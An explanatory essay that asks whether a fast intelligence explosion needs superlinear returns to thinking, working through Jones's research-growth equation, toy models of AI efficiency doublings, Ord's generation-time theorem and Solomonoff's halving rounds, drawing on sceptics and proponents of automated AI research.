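# Does a fast intelligence explosion require superlinear returns to thinking?

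## The intelligence explosion and the claim that it asks too much

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more, so that progress in AI keeps accelerating. The idea comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who drafted it in 1963 and published it in 1965 or 1966 (sources differ on the year).

Good (1966) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent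 machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. François Chollet quotes this argument, including the condition, in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, treats Good's loop as a chain of successors in which one AI makes a second, the second makes a third, and so on. The chain alone doesn't specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes. Edward Felten pointed to this gap on the blog of CITP, Princeton's centre for information technology policy. In chess, extra computing power adds less and less skill. If machine design is similar, and intelligence rises at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its present level, then after a time T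 it will have grown roughly as T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. There is then no intelligence explosion, even though each machine still builds a better one.

The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people use the term for quite different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, a stage the company says it has not reached. Ord also uses it for AI systems that only help make better ones. The broader sense is more useful because it leaves open whether a given loop speeds up, holds steady or fades.

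### How AI can improve AI

An AI company can improve several things. Better algorithms get more ability from the same computing power. Models can generate better training data themselves by writing practice problems and keeping the ones whose answers are verified as correct. The company can also improve the software around the finished model, such as the tools the model can use and the methods that let it spend longer on a hard question, as well as the chips that run it all.

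Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) groups everything except chips as software and separates designing better chips from making more of them. Each of these three routes has a built-in delay. Training a new leading model takes about three months, though adjusting an existing one takes much less. Getting a new chip design into factories and then into production takes many months, and building new chip factories takes years.

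These delays are the main reason people who fear a sudden explosion look to software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can put an improved model to work on the next one almost at once. Software research also happens entirely on computers, many of its results are easy to measure, and AI companies hold detailed records of how their own staff do it. An acceleration from software alone, with hardware held fixed, is called a software intelligence explosion.

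The software loop is the fastest route, but Forethought considered it the least likely to keep accelerating. It very roughly estimated that the software loop had about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, chip design about 65% and chip production about 80%. A slower explosion could therefore still happen through hardware if the software loop were weak.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) describes the path that optimists about speed expect. AI first becomes good enough at programming to automate AI research. Within a few months, it produces the data and simulated practice environments for its successors and finds a learning method that needs about as few examples as a person does. The resulting systems then learn other fields with little human data. The sequence takes less than a year.

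### Fast and runaway

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion by its speed, as a period when advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. Other writers use the term to mean runaway progress, in which the rate of growth keeps rising.

Fast progress and runaway progress can each happen without the other. A laboratory that automates its research might move at ten times its old pace and then stay at that pace. It would make a decade of progress in a year, which is fast, but it would not keep accelerating. A feedback loop that raises the growth rate by 1% of its value every year is a runaway by definition, yet hardly anyone would notice it for a long time. Forethought describes an intermediate case, where automation gives an initial burst and progress then slows because the loop is too weak to maintain it. Ord adds that even growth faster than exponential need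 not reach infinity at a finite date, contrary to the popular picture of a "singularity".

The distinction matters because many sceptics of a runaway explosion still expect very rapid progress. Noah Smith notes on his blog, Noahpinion, that within three years AI went from unreliable addition to solving mathematics problems that nobody had been able to solve, and that nobody calls this an intelligence explosion. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (November 2026), Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, separates two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology helps to make more and better versions of itself, as iron tools helped smiths to make iron. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its own successor. Ball sees almost no evidence of strong recursion at AI companies, but ample evidence of weak recursion. METR, an independent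 evaluation group, recently found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Ball thinks weak recursion could still make capabilities rise faster over the coming year than they ever have.

### The sceptical argument

The case against an explosion has four premises.

1. A runaway requires gains that outpace the rising difficulty of further improvement, round after round.
2. Measured returns to research diminish.
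3. Overcoming those diminishing returns would take repeated, coherent breakthroughs that compound, and no person or society has shown that it can produce them.
4. Running more copies of present AI systems does not supply such breakthroughs.

Therefore a fast intelligence explosion is unlikely.

Sceptics differ in which of these they stress. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, comes close to making the whole argument in two guest essays on Smith's blog in the autumn of 2026. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he sorts self-improvement into five types. Type 1 is AI that makes human researchers more productive. Types 2 to 4 are increasingly autonomous but still face diminishing returns. Type 5 is runaway self-improvement, which Naam doubts will happen without accelerating returns and a major conceptual breakthrough. He estimates from the available data that today's loop would have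 to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He also says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be the next to do so.

People who disagree about whether an explosion is likely agree that it requires gains to outpace difficulty. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, an attempt to formalize Good's thesis, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning what a mind gains by using its thinking to improve its thinking. Chan and colleagues, who take an explosion seriously, express the same requirement as a ratio that must stay above 1. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, divides it into three conditions in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026): models must keep producing models in a closed loop, each model must yield a bigger improvement than the last, and friction must not cancel out the gains. He expects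 friction to break all three conditions.

The standard example of diminishing returns is the computer chip. Between 1971 and 2014 the industry doubled hardware capacity about every two years, but only by using far more money and labour. An online *Summary* of David Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* reports that, on one leading estimate he uses, research productivity fell eighteen-fold over the period. The explanation, familiar from other fields, is that people find the easy discoveries first. Lambert makes a related point with what Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the complexity brake, the idea that the further science gets in understanding intelligence, the harder the next step becomes.

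The premise about breakthroughs combines a claim about what self-improvement needs with a claim about history. On the first claim, Lambert grants that AI will make the industry extremely good at hill climbing, which means steadily improving a score through small changes. But he doubts that this will produce a new paradigm, such as models that keep learning after their training ends. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Herbie Bradley, who expects models to take over the work of junior researchers, but not the setting of a long-term agenda with "a tractable sequence of breakthroughs".

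Versions of the historical claim differ greatly in strength. Ball claims that strong recursion has never happened: each human generation adds to the knowledge of the last, but parents do not design better brains for their children. An earlier essay, *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, infers from the Earth's continued existence that no recursive process on it has ever spiralled completely out of control. Neither is quite the same as claiming that no person or society has ever sustained compounding breakthroughs, and evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for another.

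The remaining possibility is that a large number of AIs could drive the explosion. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of AI minds working together. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, replies that adding agents makes a group much faster but does much less to raise the difficulty of the problems it can solve. He finds it hard to picture even billions of copies of present models making "repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems". Lambert argues that extra agents add less and less because near-identical models draw on the same stock of ideas and increasingly repeat what others have tried. For now, people also limit how many agents can be put to use. A researcher can usefully direct three or four, some can manage thirty or forty, and very few could think of three hundred tasks a day.

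The argument's first premise is about a runaway, but its conclusion is about a fast explosion, so a sceptic must also assume that only a runaway could fit years of progress into months.

### Self-improvement as engineering

Most people on the other side reply that the work does not require great ideas, rather than that AI will have them on schedule. Ball gave an early outline of this argument in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026). He described AI research as largely finding optimisations in complicated software, designing and testing experiments, and building the interfaces through which people use models. Much of that is software engineering, at which models were already becoming highly competent. He expected the effective workforce of each leading laboratory to grow within a year or two from a few thousand to tens and then hundreds of thousands,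 nearly all of it AI. He left open whether the result would be faster progress of the familiar kind or a change in the nature of AI.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has since made the case by analogy with mathematics. In the passages that Noahpinion quotes, he argues that AI solved hard mathematical problems through persistence and an unusual ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and so picked a lot of low-hanging fruit. He thinks the same approach works for AI research, because its results can also be checked and a model can practise on it thousands of times. He adds that models work at about ten times human speed and need no nights or weekends off, so one automated researcher would do roughly fifty times as much in a week as a human one. Among other things, these researchers would build tens of thousands of times more practice environments for training than exist now.

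Chan and colleagues, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, describe how automated AI research would accelerate itself. Once AI reaches expert level in AI research at today's running costs, one leading company's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Their work would make models more capable and cheaper to run, so the same chips could support a larger and abler workforce. Even at the present pace of efficiency gains, the automated workforce would grow a hundredfold over months or years, whereas the number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. They also suggest that the number of researchers matters, because AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many human researchers.

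They list four things that could hold the process back: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and steps that take time, such as long training runs. So on the engineering view, research may get harder, but a growing volume of competent work can make up the difference without needing a breakthrough. A sceptic can accept the point about persistence and still ask whether the volume of work grows fast enough.

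Forecasts within this camp are bold. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) put the chance at 60% or more that an AI system could build its successor with no human involved by the end of 2028. The doubters can be closer to this camp than the argument suggests. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation Patel (2026) published in late November, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose *AI 2027* scenario made the idea widely known, put it above 50%.

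### How AI researchers divide

AI researchers are divided in the same way. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, most often about computing power.

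Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through incremental improvement. Academics more often saw fundamental obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome. One professor agreed with the company researchers, describing the work as an enormous search through design choices and seeing no obstacle to automating what a doctoral student does. A doctoral student disagreed, arguing that paradigm-shifting ideas demand a deeper intelligence than brainstorming does, and that nobody can recognise such ideas in advance.

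To explain the disagreement, company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail up close, while some sceptics pointed out that firms that depend on investors have reason to exaggerate.

The study is better evidence of how people reason than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, did not sample at random, and found some participants through others' recommendations. They also gave participants a definition in which each new AI arrives faster than the last and the result is exponential growth. Those two descriptions do not quite match, because exponential growth has a constant percentage rate. Two people who agreed that an explosion was possible may therefore have had different things in mind. The interviews also predate the AI developments of 2026.

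Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out. Optimists and sceptics among them often agreed that having the ideas would be harder to automate. Two of the fifteen thought the difficult part was validation, because models can already produce many ideas but the skill of telling good ones from bad is rare.

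## What superlinear returns are and when a feedback loop runs away

Returns are superlinear when doubling an input more than doubles the output. Sceptics often argue that an intelligence explosion needs superlinear returns to thinking, and that research shows diminishing returns instead. Whether an explosion needs them depends on which input and output the sceptics mean. "Returns to thinking" is used for at least three relationships, and a feedback loop can have superlinear returns in one and diminishing returns in another.

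### Three relationships with one name

*Returns to effort* relate the amount of thinking to its results, such as how many more discoveries a laboratory makes when it doubles its researchers or lets a model reason for twice as long. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives one reason to expect these returns to fall steeply. Someone who can roughly tell which lines of inquiry are promising will follow the best ones first. If their promise varies by many orders of magnitude, total progress approaches a ceiling however long the person keeps thinking. For example, if each line of inquiry is worth half as much as the one before, all of them together are worth only twice as much as the first. The essay acknowledges that a model in which people follow the best lines first largely assumes its conclusion.

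*Returns to capability* relate how good AI already is to how fast it is improving. Toby Ord works mainly with this relationship in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If the level of AI, A, rises at a rate proportional to A, growth is exponential, as in an animal population where births exceed deaths by a fixed percentage. If the rate is proportional to the square root of A, growth is slower, and A rises as the square of time. If the rate is proportional to A squared, A goes to infinity at a finite date.

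In his chess argument on the CITP blog, Edward Felten uses evidence about effort in chess to draw a conclusion about capability in machine intelligence. He connects the two by assuming that designing machines is like playing chess. Having studied the theory of computational difficulty, he finds this very plausible, but he says that nobody can know for sure.

*Returns per generation* compare each AI system with the successor it builds. Yudkowsky introduced this version using the example of a nuclear pile, where k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. In the first pile to sustain a reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. He then described three possible futures for AI. If k is below 1, self-improvement dies out. If k is slightly above 1, AI improves roughly exponentially, as the world economy has grown for decades,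 and if k is far above 1, there is an intelligence explosion.

A constant k above 1 keeps a reaction going, but it doesn't make the growth rate rise. Neither does the "proportionality thesis" that Yudkowsky quotes from the philosopher David Chalmers, which says that a given increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. In percentage terms, if one system can build a successor 10% better than itself, the successor can do the same, so every generation gains 10%. Nathan Lambert's condition is stricter because it requires each model to bring a bigger improvement than the last. A loop could satisfy Chalmers's thesis forever without meeting that condition.

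### A ladder of returns

"Diminishing returns" also covers a huge range. Naam arranges the possibilities as a ladder, from the most generous returns to the least.

| Returns | What more input brings | Input needed to double the output |
|---|---|---|
| Superlinear | Twice the input, more than twice the output | Less than 2 times |
| Linear | Twice the input, twice the output | 2 times |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | Output grows as the square root of input | 4 times |
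| Power law, exponent 0.2 | Output grows much more slowly than input | 32 times |
| Power law, exponent 0.1 | Output barely responds | 1,024 times |
| Logarithmic | Each multiplication of input adds the same amount | More at every doubling |
| Sub-logarithmic | Each multiplication of input adds less than the last | More still, or no amount is enough |

The logarithmic rung is much worse than it may sound. If every tenfold increase in computing power adds five points to a test score, going from 20 points to 40 takes 10,000 times as much computing power, and going from 40 to 80 takes another hundred million times as much. Naam places the error of language models during initial training on the power-law rungs, because it falls as a power of the resources used. He thinks many curves of test scores against reasoning time look roughly logarithmic.

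But the rung depends on what counts as output. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, assume that each doubling of cumulative research yields a fixed number of doublings in AI software quality. This relationship is logarithmic if output means the number of doublings, but it is a power law, with an exponent that may well be greater than 1, if output means the quality itself. They think this form is natural because new ideas get harder to find, but each idea improves software by a percentage rather than a fixed amount.

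Whether self-improvement will run away depends on how much of the output returns as input and how much harder the next round has become, so you can't tell from a position on the ladder alone.

### How diminishing returns can feed a runaway

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model. An automated researcher writes one paper a month, and the papers make AI run more efficiently, so a fixed stock of computers can support more researchers. The first doubling in efficiency takes two papers, which one researcher writes in two months. The same computers can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because the number of papers needed triples with each doubling in efficiency, while the number of researchers only doubles.

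If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the requirement keeps growing by half each time, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and in the model an infinite number of doublings fit into eight months. Research still gets harder at every step, but the workforce doubles each time while the work needed for the next doubling grows by only half. The dividing line is a requirement that exactly doubles each time, which gives steady exponential growth.

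Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, find the same pattern in human population. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million at the start of the common era, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion in 1960. More people could farm more land and also invented better ways to farm it, so on average doubling the population more than doubled the output that supports it. Population growth has since slowed. Davidson and colleagues expect any accelerating loop to slow eventually too, with the acceleration forming the early part of an S-shaped curve.

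The economist Charles Jones supplied the equation from which, as Ord notes, several recent models of self-improving AI start:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the rate at which A, the efficiency of AI, rises. Efficiency here means how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets how productive that labour is.

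The two exponents matter most. The duplication parameter, λ (lambda), sets how strongly progress responds to effort. At λ = 1, doubling the labour doubles the pace of progress. Below 1, doubling the labour less than doubles the pace, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. λ is therefore the exponent on Naam's ladder when the input is research labour and the output is the pace of progress. The difficulty parameter, β (beta), sets how quickly further improvements get harder. At β = 0, each 1% improvement takes as much labour as the last, and above 0 it takes more.

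Consider first a laboratory with a fixed number of human researchers. Dividing both sides by A gives its percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ L^λ A^(−β)

With L fixed and β above 0, the growth rate falls as A rises, so a team of fixed size makes slower and slower progress in percentage terms. Technology has nevertheless kept growing exponentially, which Jones attributed to population growth that technology itself made possible.

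Next, let AI do all the research. The amount of labour is now the computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it, so L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Higher efficiency now enlarges the workforce, which raises the growth rate by a factor that depends on λ. It also means researchers have used up the easier improvements, which lowers the growth rate by a factor that depends on β. With computing power fixed, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller.

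Returns to capability are superlinear whenever λ is greater than β, because the growth exponent, p = 1 + λ − β, is then above 1. This doesn't require λ to exceed 1, so returns to effort can diminish substantially. If λ is 0.6, for example, doubling the pace of research takes about 3.2 times as much effort, which is well down Naam's ladder, but the loop still accelerates if β is 0.4.

The sceptic's first premise, that a runaway requires gains that outpace rising difficulty round after round, is correct as a claim about λ and β but false if it means that more thinking must bring more than proportionate results. Naam's five types separate diminishing returns from runaway self-improvement, but the two can occur together in Jones's equation. As Naam points out, Chan and colleagues do assume superlinear returns to effort, with a doubling of research labour speeding up software progress by about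 2.6 times, but a runaway doesn't depend on that assumption.

Naam's argument is stronger for logarithmic returns. He argues that the loop can't sustain itself if more researchers bring only logarithmic gains and each doubling of efficiency needs a fixed percentage more research than the last. If the logarithm of L replaces L^λ in the equation, the benefit of a growing workforce rises more slowly than any power of A, so rising difficulty eventually outweighs it, however small β is.

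The letter r stands for two different quantities in this literature. Eth and Davidson use it for the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles, which in the simplest model is λ divided by β. Ord uses it for the growth exponent, p. Both exceed 1 under the same condition, but with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the returns ratio is 1.5 and the growth exponent is 1.2. The ratio is enough to tell whether the loop accelerates, but the exponent is a better guide to how sharply it does.

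### What the simple model assumes

Whenever p is above 1, this model produces singular growth, in which A reaches infinity at a finite date. This result depends partly on the choice of a power law. Growth is singular if the time needed for each small gain, added up all the way to infinity, has a finite total. Ord shows that if A rises at a rate proportional to A log A, growth is faster than exponential but the total time is infinite. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. Singular growth is useful for describing part of the path, which might cover a very large range of ability before some limit takes over.

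The equation also models gains in efficiency but not in capability. More efficient AI means more workers of the same ability, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also spend some of its research effort on becoming more intelligent. A sceptic such as Naam could accept the entire derivation and still deny that it leads to superintelligence, arguing that a larger workforce of present models would not solve much harder problems. Eth and Davidson try to cover both kinds of progress by counting an improvement in ability as a "doubling" of software if it adds as much research output as a doubling of efficiency would. The equation then still applies, but it is difficult to measure how much research output an improvement in ability adds.

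The derivation covers a single loop with a fixed amount of computing power. When AI also improves chips, or makes more of them, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill add the loops' returns ratios together. Two loops with ratios of 0.6 would each fade alone but would accelerate together, because the two kinds of progress multiply each other. Better software on twice as many chips provides more research labour than either improvement alone.

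In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend this to an economy of many research sectors and add a financial loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive in their model when the combined strength of all the loops overcomes diminishing returns. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years, but that result doesn't establish that automating software research alone could lead to one.

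### A slow runaway and a fast fade

A loop can pass the test for a runaway and still be slow. Suppose a laboratory's AI takes 12 months to double in efficiency, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^(λ−β), or 2^0.2, which is about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. The first takes 12 months, the second 10.4, the third 9.1 and so on. The infinite series of doublings takes about 93 months in total.

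This growth is singular, but it accelerates slowly at first. After five doublings and nearly four years, progress is only twice as fast as it was at the start. Most of the acceleration comes in the last year or two, when the model is least likely to hold.

If β rises to 0.9 and λ stays at 0.6, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, so the loop fades. But if automation also gives the laboratory ten times as much research effort at the outset, progress speeds up by a factor of 10^0.6, or about 4, and the first doubling takes 3 months instead of 12. The next four take 3.7, 4.6, 5.6 and 6.9 months. The five doublings produce a 32-fold improvement in about 24 months, even though the loop never meets the condition for acceleration.

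The table compares both cases with a laboratory that keeps doubling every 12 months. It shows how many months each takes to reach a given total improvement.

| Improvement in efficiency | Steady pace | Slow runaway (β = 0.4) | Fast fade (β = 0.9, tenfold jump in effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| 8 times | 36 | 32 | 11 |
| 32 times | 60 | 46 | 24 |
| 256 times | 96 | 62 | 56 |
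| 1,024 times | 120 | 70 | 91 |

The fading loop stays ahead of the runaway loop for more than five years, so it would be the greater near-term concern for anyone worried about how much time society has to adapt. It would also mislead anyone who watched only for acceleration, because after the initial jump each doubling would take longer than the one before.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill treat the initial speed-up and the later acceleration as separate questions. The initial speed-up depends mainly on λ and on how much extra effort automation brings, while acceleration depends on whether λ exceeds β. Showing that λ is smaller than β would therefore rule out a software-only runaway, at least in this model, but it would not settle how large the initial speed-up is.

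Eth and Davidson give an example with more aggressive assumptions, in which software is doubling every month when AI first automates all of AI research, and the returns ratio is only 0.7. Later doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year, which they thought roughly comparable to the annual improvement of leading AI systems in 2025 from all sources, including more and better chips. But this improvement would happen with hardware fixed, and with systems that could already do all the work of an AI researcher.

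Two loops with the same returns ratio can also run at different speeds. The ratio is 1.5 both when λ = 1 and β = 0.67 and when λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4. If the first doubling takes 12 months in both cases, the loop with λ = 1 reaches the model's finite date after about 58 months, and the loop with λ = 0.6 reaches it after about 93. Even a precise estimate of the ratio would therefore not be enough to determine the timing.

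### The hard intelligence hypothesis

Some online writers on AI takeoff defend what they call the hard intelligence hypothesis. They use "hard" roughly as computer scientists do, since many computational problems need resources that grow much faster than the size of the problem. The number of possible designs for a mind also grows enormously as the designs get more complex. If improving intelligence is like this, each further gain requires disproportionately more resources. On this view, a fast takeoff requires returns to cognitive reinvestment to stay superlinear over a long range of capability, and there is little reason to expect that they will.

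They need "superlinear" to refer to returns per generation. They give every AI system the same length of time to build the best successor it can with all its resources, then compare the successor with its parent. If each successor is better by the same factor, growth is exponential. For growth to accelerate beyond that, the factor has to rise, so over some range a parent that is twice as capable must produce a successor that is more than twice as capable. A runaway requires such a range when generations have a fixed length.

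Most of the support for the hypothesis, however, concerns returns to effort. Vast search spaces and high computing costs suggest that λ is small or that β is large. They don't show directly how a successor will compare with its parent, because a better parent also brings more labour to the task. In the slow runaway above, returns to effort diminish and improvements keep getting harder. But if we divide its progress into 12-month generations, efficiency rises by a factor of 2.0 in the first, 2.2 in the second, 2.6 in the third and 3.3 in the fourth. The hypothesis's defenders consider such a superlinear stretch unlikely, but here it arises from assumptions they accept.

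This reply would not work against a stronger form of the hypothesis. If each equal gain in the pace of research took ten times as much effort as the last, returns to effort would be logarithmic, and the loop would fade if improvements got even slightly harder. Its defenders would need evidence that AI research as a whole is this hard, not just that some famous computational problems are.

The length of a superlinear stretch matters, because a short one may accomplish little. The growth rate is proportional to A^(p−1). With p = 2, a tenfold increase in efficiency makes progress ten times faster. The same acceleration requires a hundredfold increase with p = 1.5 and a 100,000-fold increase with p = 1.2. A loop with p barely above 1 could therefore reach some limit long before it accelerated much.

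The fast fade could happen even if returns were never superlinear, since its 32-fold gain in two years comes from a jump in effort, not from rising returns. The fixed length of a generation is another assumption. Better AI may also shorten the time it takes to build a successor, and then even equal gains per generation would arrive faster and faster.

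## Time round the loop and the choice of scale

Ord uses the term "generation time" for how long one round of improvement takes, borrowing it from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In his August 2026 paper, he argues that most models of self-improving AI neglect generation time, and that it largely determines whether growth can be singular.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

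In the growth law of the previous section, anything faster than exponential is also singular. That is not true of the equation that Ord uses as a counterexample:

dA/dt = A log A

The percentage growth rate is now log A. It has no upper limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. To see why A still never reaches infinity, call its logarithm x. The rate of change of x is the percentage growth rate of A, which is x itself:

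dx/dt = x

So x grows exponentially and is finite at every date. If we choose the unit of time so that A goes from 2 to 4 in the first year, A then squares every year. It reaches 16 after two years, 256 after three, 65,536 after four and more than four billion after five. The doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and the sum of that series grows without limit.

The roboticist Hans Moravec found this gap long before Ord did. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he showed that if A grows at a rate of A(1 + log A), its growth is double exponential with no singularity, and that squaring the logarithmic factor brings the singularity back. He also showed that when the growth rate is a power of A, the singularity comes later as the exponent gets closer to 1. If A starts at 1, it reaches infinity after 1 unit of time with an exponent of 2, after 10 units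 with 1.1, and after 100 units with 1.01.

The A log A form might plausibly occur in practice. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who thought that a network's value to each user grows with the logarithm of the number of users, n, so its total value grows as n log n. Ord gives a version for AI, in which each automated researcher contributes a little more when there are more of them to learn from. He admits that the range of such equations is narrow and that growth could easily fall outside it if ideas get at all harder to find. If improvement were continuous, he would treat the A log A case as a footnote.

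### Improvement in rounds

AI improves in steps. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also grows in steps, because the sound takes time to travel back to the microphone. When they are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, which is short enough for a continuous equation to be a good approximation. A step in AI development can last months or years, so a continuous equation may describe it less well.

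Singular growth is impossible with rounds of fixed length, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose each one-year round adds the square of A to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This is double exponential growth, whereas the same rule in a continuous equation would take A to infinity after one year.

Ord's theorem covers rounds of any length. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the times that successive rounds take. Then A has a singularity if and only if both of these hold:

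- the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite;
- A grows without bound as the rounds go on.

Ord calls the first of these the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes fit infinitely many steps into a finite time. The proof is short. If the sum is infinite, only finitely many rounds happen before any date, so A is still finite then. If A has an upper bound, no number of rounds takes it to infinity. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a definite date, and A passes every finite level before that date.

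Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other, and whether growth is singular is a poor guide to how much A will change in the next few years. In one of Ord's examples, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, and each multiplies A by 2 to the power A. Starting from 1, A has more than 600 digits after four rounds, or just over two years, yet there is no singularity because the round times have no finite sum. In his other example, the rounds shorten very slightly faster, as 1 divided by n to the power 1.01, and the nth round adds only 1/n to A. After four rounds A has grown only from 1 to about 3, but this process is singular and A reaches infinity after about a century.

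### Solomonoff's halving rounds

The standard example comes from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI. In Ord's simplified version, computing speed doubles every two years until AI takes over the research behind it. After that, each doubling also doubles the speed of the AI researchers, which halves the time to the next doubling. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, so infinitely many fit into 4 years.

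Now suppose that no round can take less than three months. The table shows how much faster computers have become in each case.

| Months since the start | No minimum round | Three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 36 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 42 | 8 times | 8 times |
| 45 | 16 times | 16 times |
| 48 | Infinite | 32 times |
| 60 | – | 512 times |
| 72 | – | 8,192 times |

With the minimum in place, the growth rate stops rising after 45 months. Speed then doubles every three months, eight times as often as at the start, and so rises sixteenfold every year.

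Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a more detailed model, in which the cost of computing halves every four years while only people work on it, and every two years once there is as much AI labour as human labour in computer science. How soon the model reaches infinity depends on spending. If a year's budget buys AI equal to the whole human community at starting prices, it takes 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years.

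Solomonoff did not believe the infinity would occur. He wrote that infinities in science usually mark the point where equations break down, and that falling costs had so far depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor. He still thought growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely within the 11 years. To convey this, he asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, quantum mechanics, rockets, nuclear power, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year.

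Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, asked how much computers would have to help to produce a singularity. If computers produce knowledge, and computing power grows in proportion to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially. If computing power grows as the square of knowledge, because computers become both faster and more numerous, the result is a singularity. Moravec was surprised that such a mild assumption was enough. The theorem makes this less surprising. If the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the total time grows without limit. If it is n² times as fast, they take 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.6.

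The programmer Hal Finney had presented similar mathematics, but he doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. He cited diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating ever more computers and people (quoted in Hanson 1999, *Re: Hans Moravec*).

### What stops rounds from shrinking

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. AI systems improve through several loops of very different lengths. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, designing a better method for a model's initial training takes months, and rewriting the software around a finished model can take seconds. The quickest loops improve only a small part of what makes a system good at research. An agent that repeatedly redesigns the software around its model will probably soon run out of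 improvements unless the model changes too.

The slower loops include steps that more thinking can shorten but probably not eliminate. A factory has to make a new chip before anyone can use it. A laboratory eventually has to train a large model to find out whether a method works at that scale, and then it has to train the successor.

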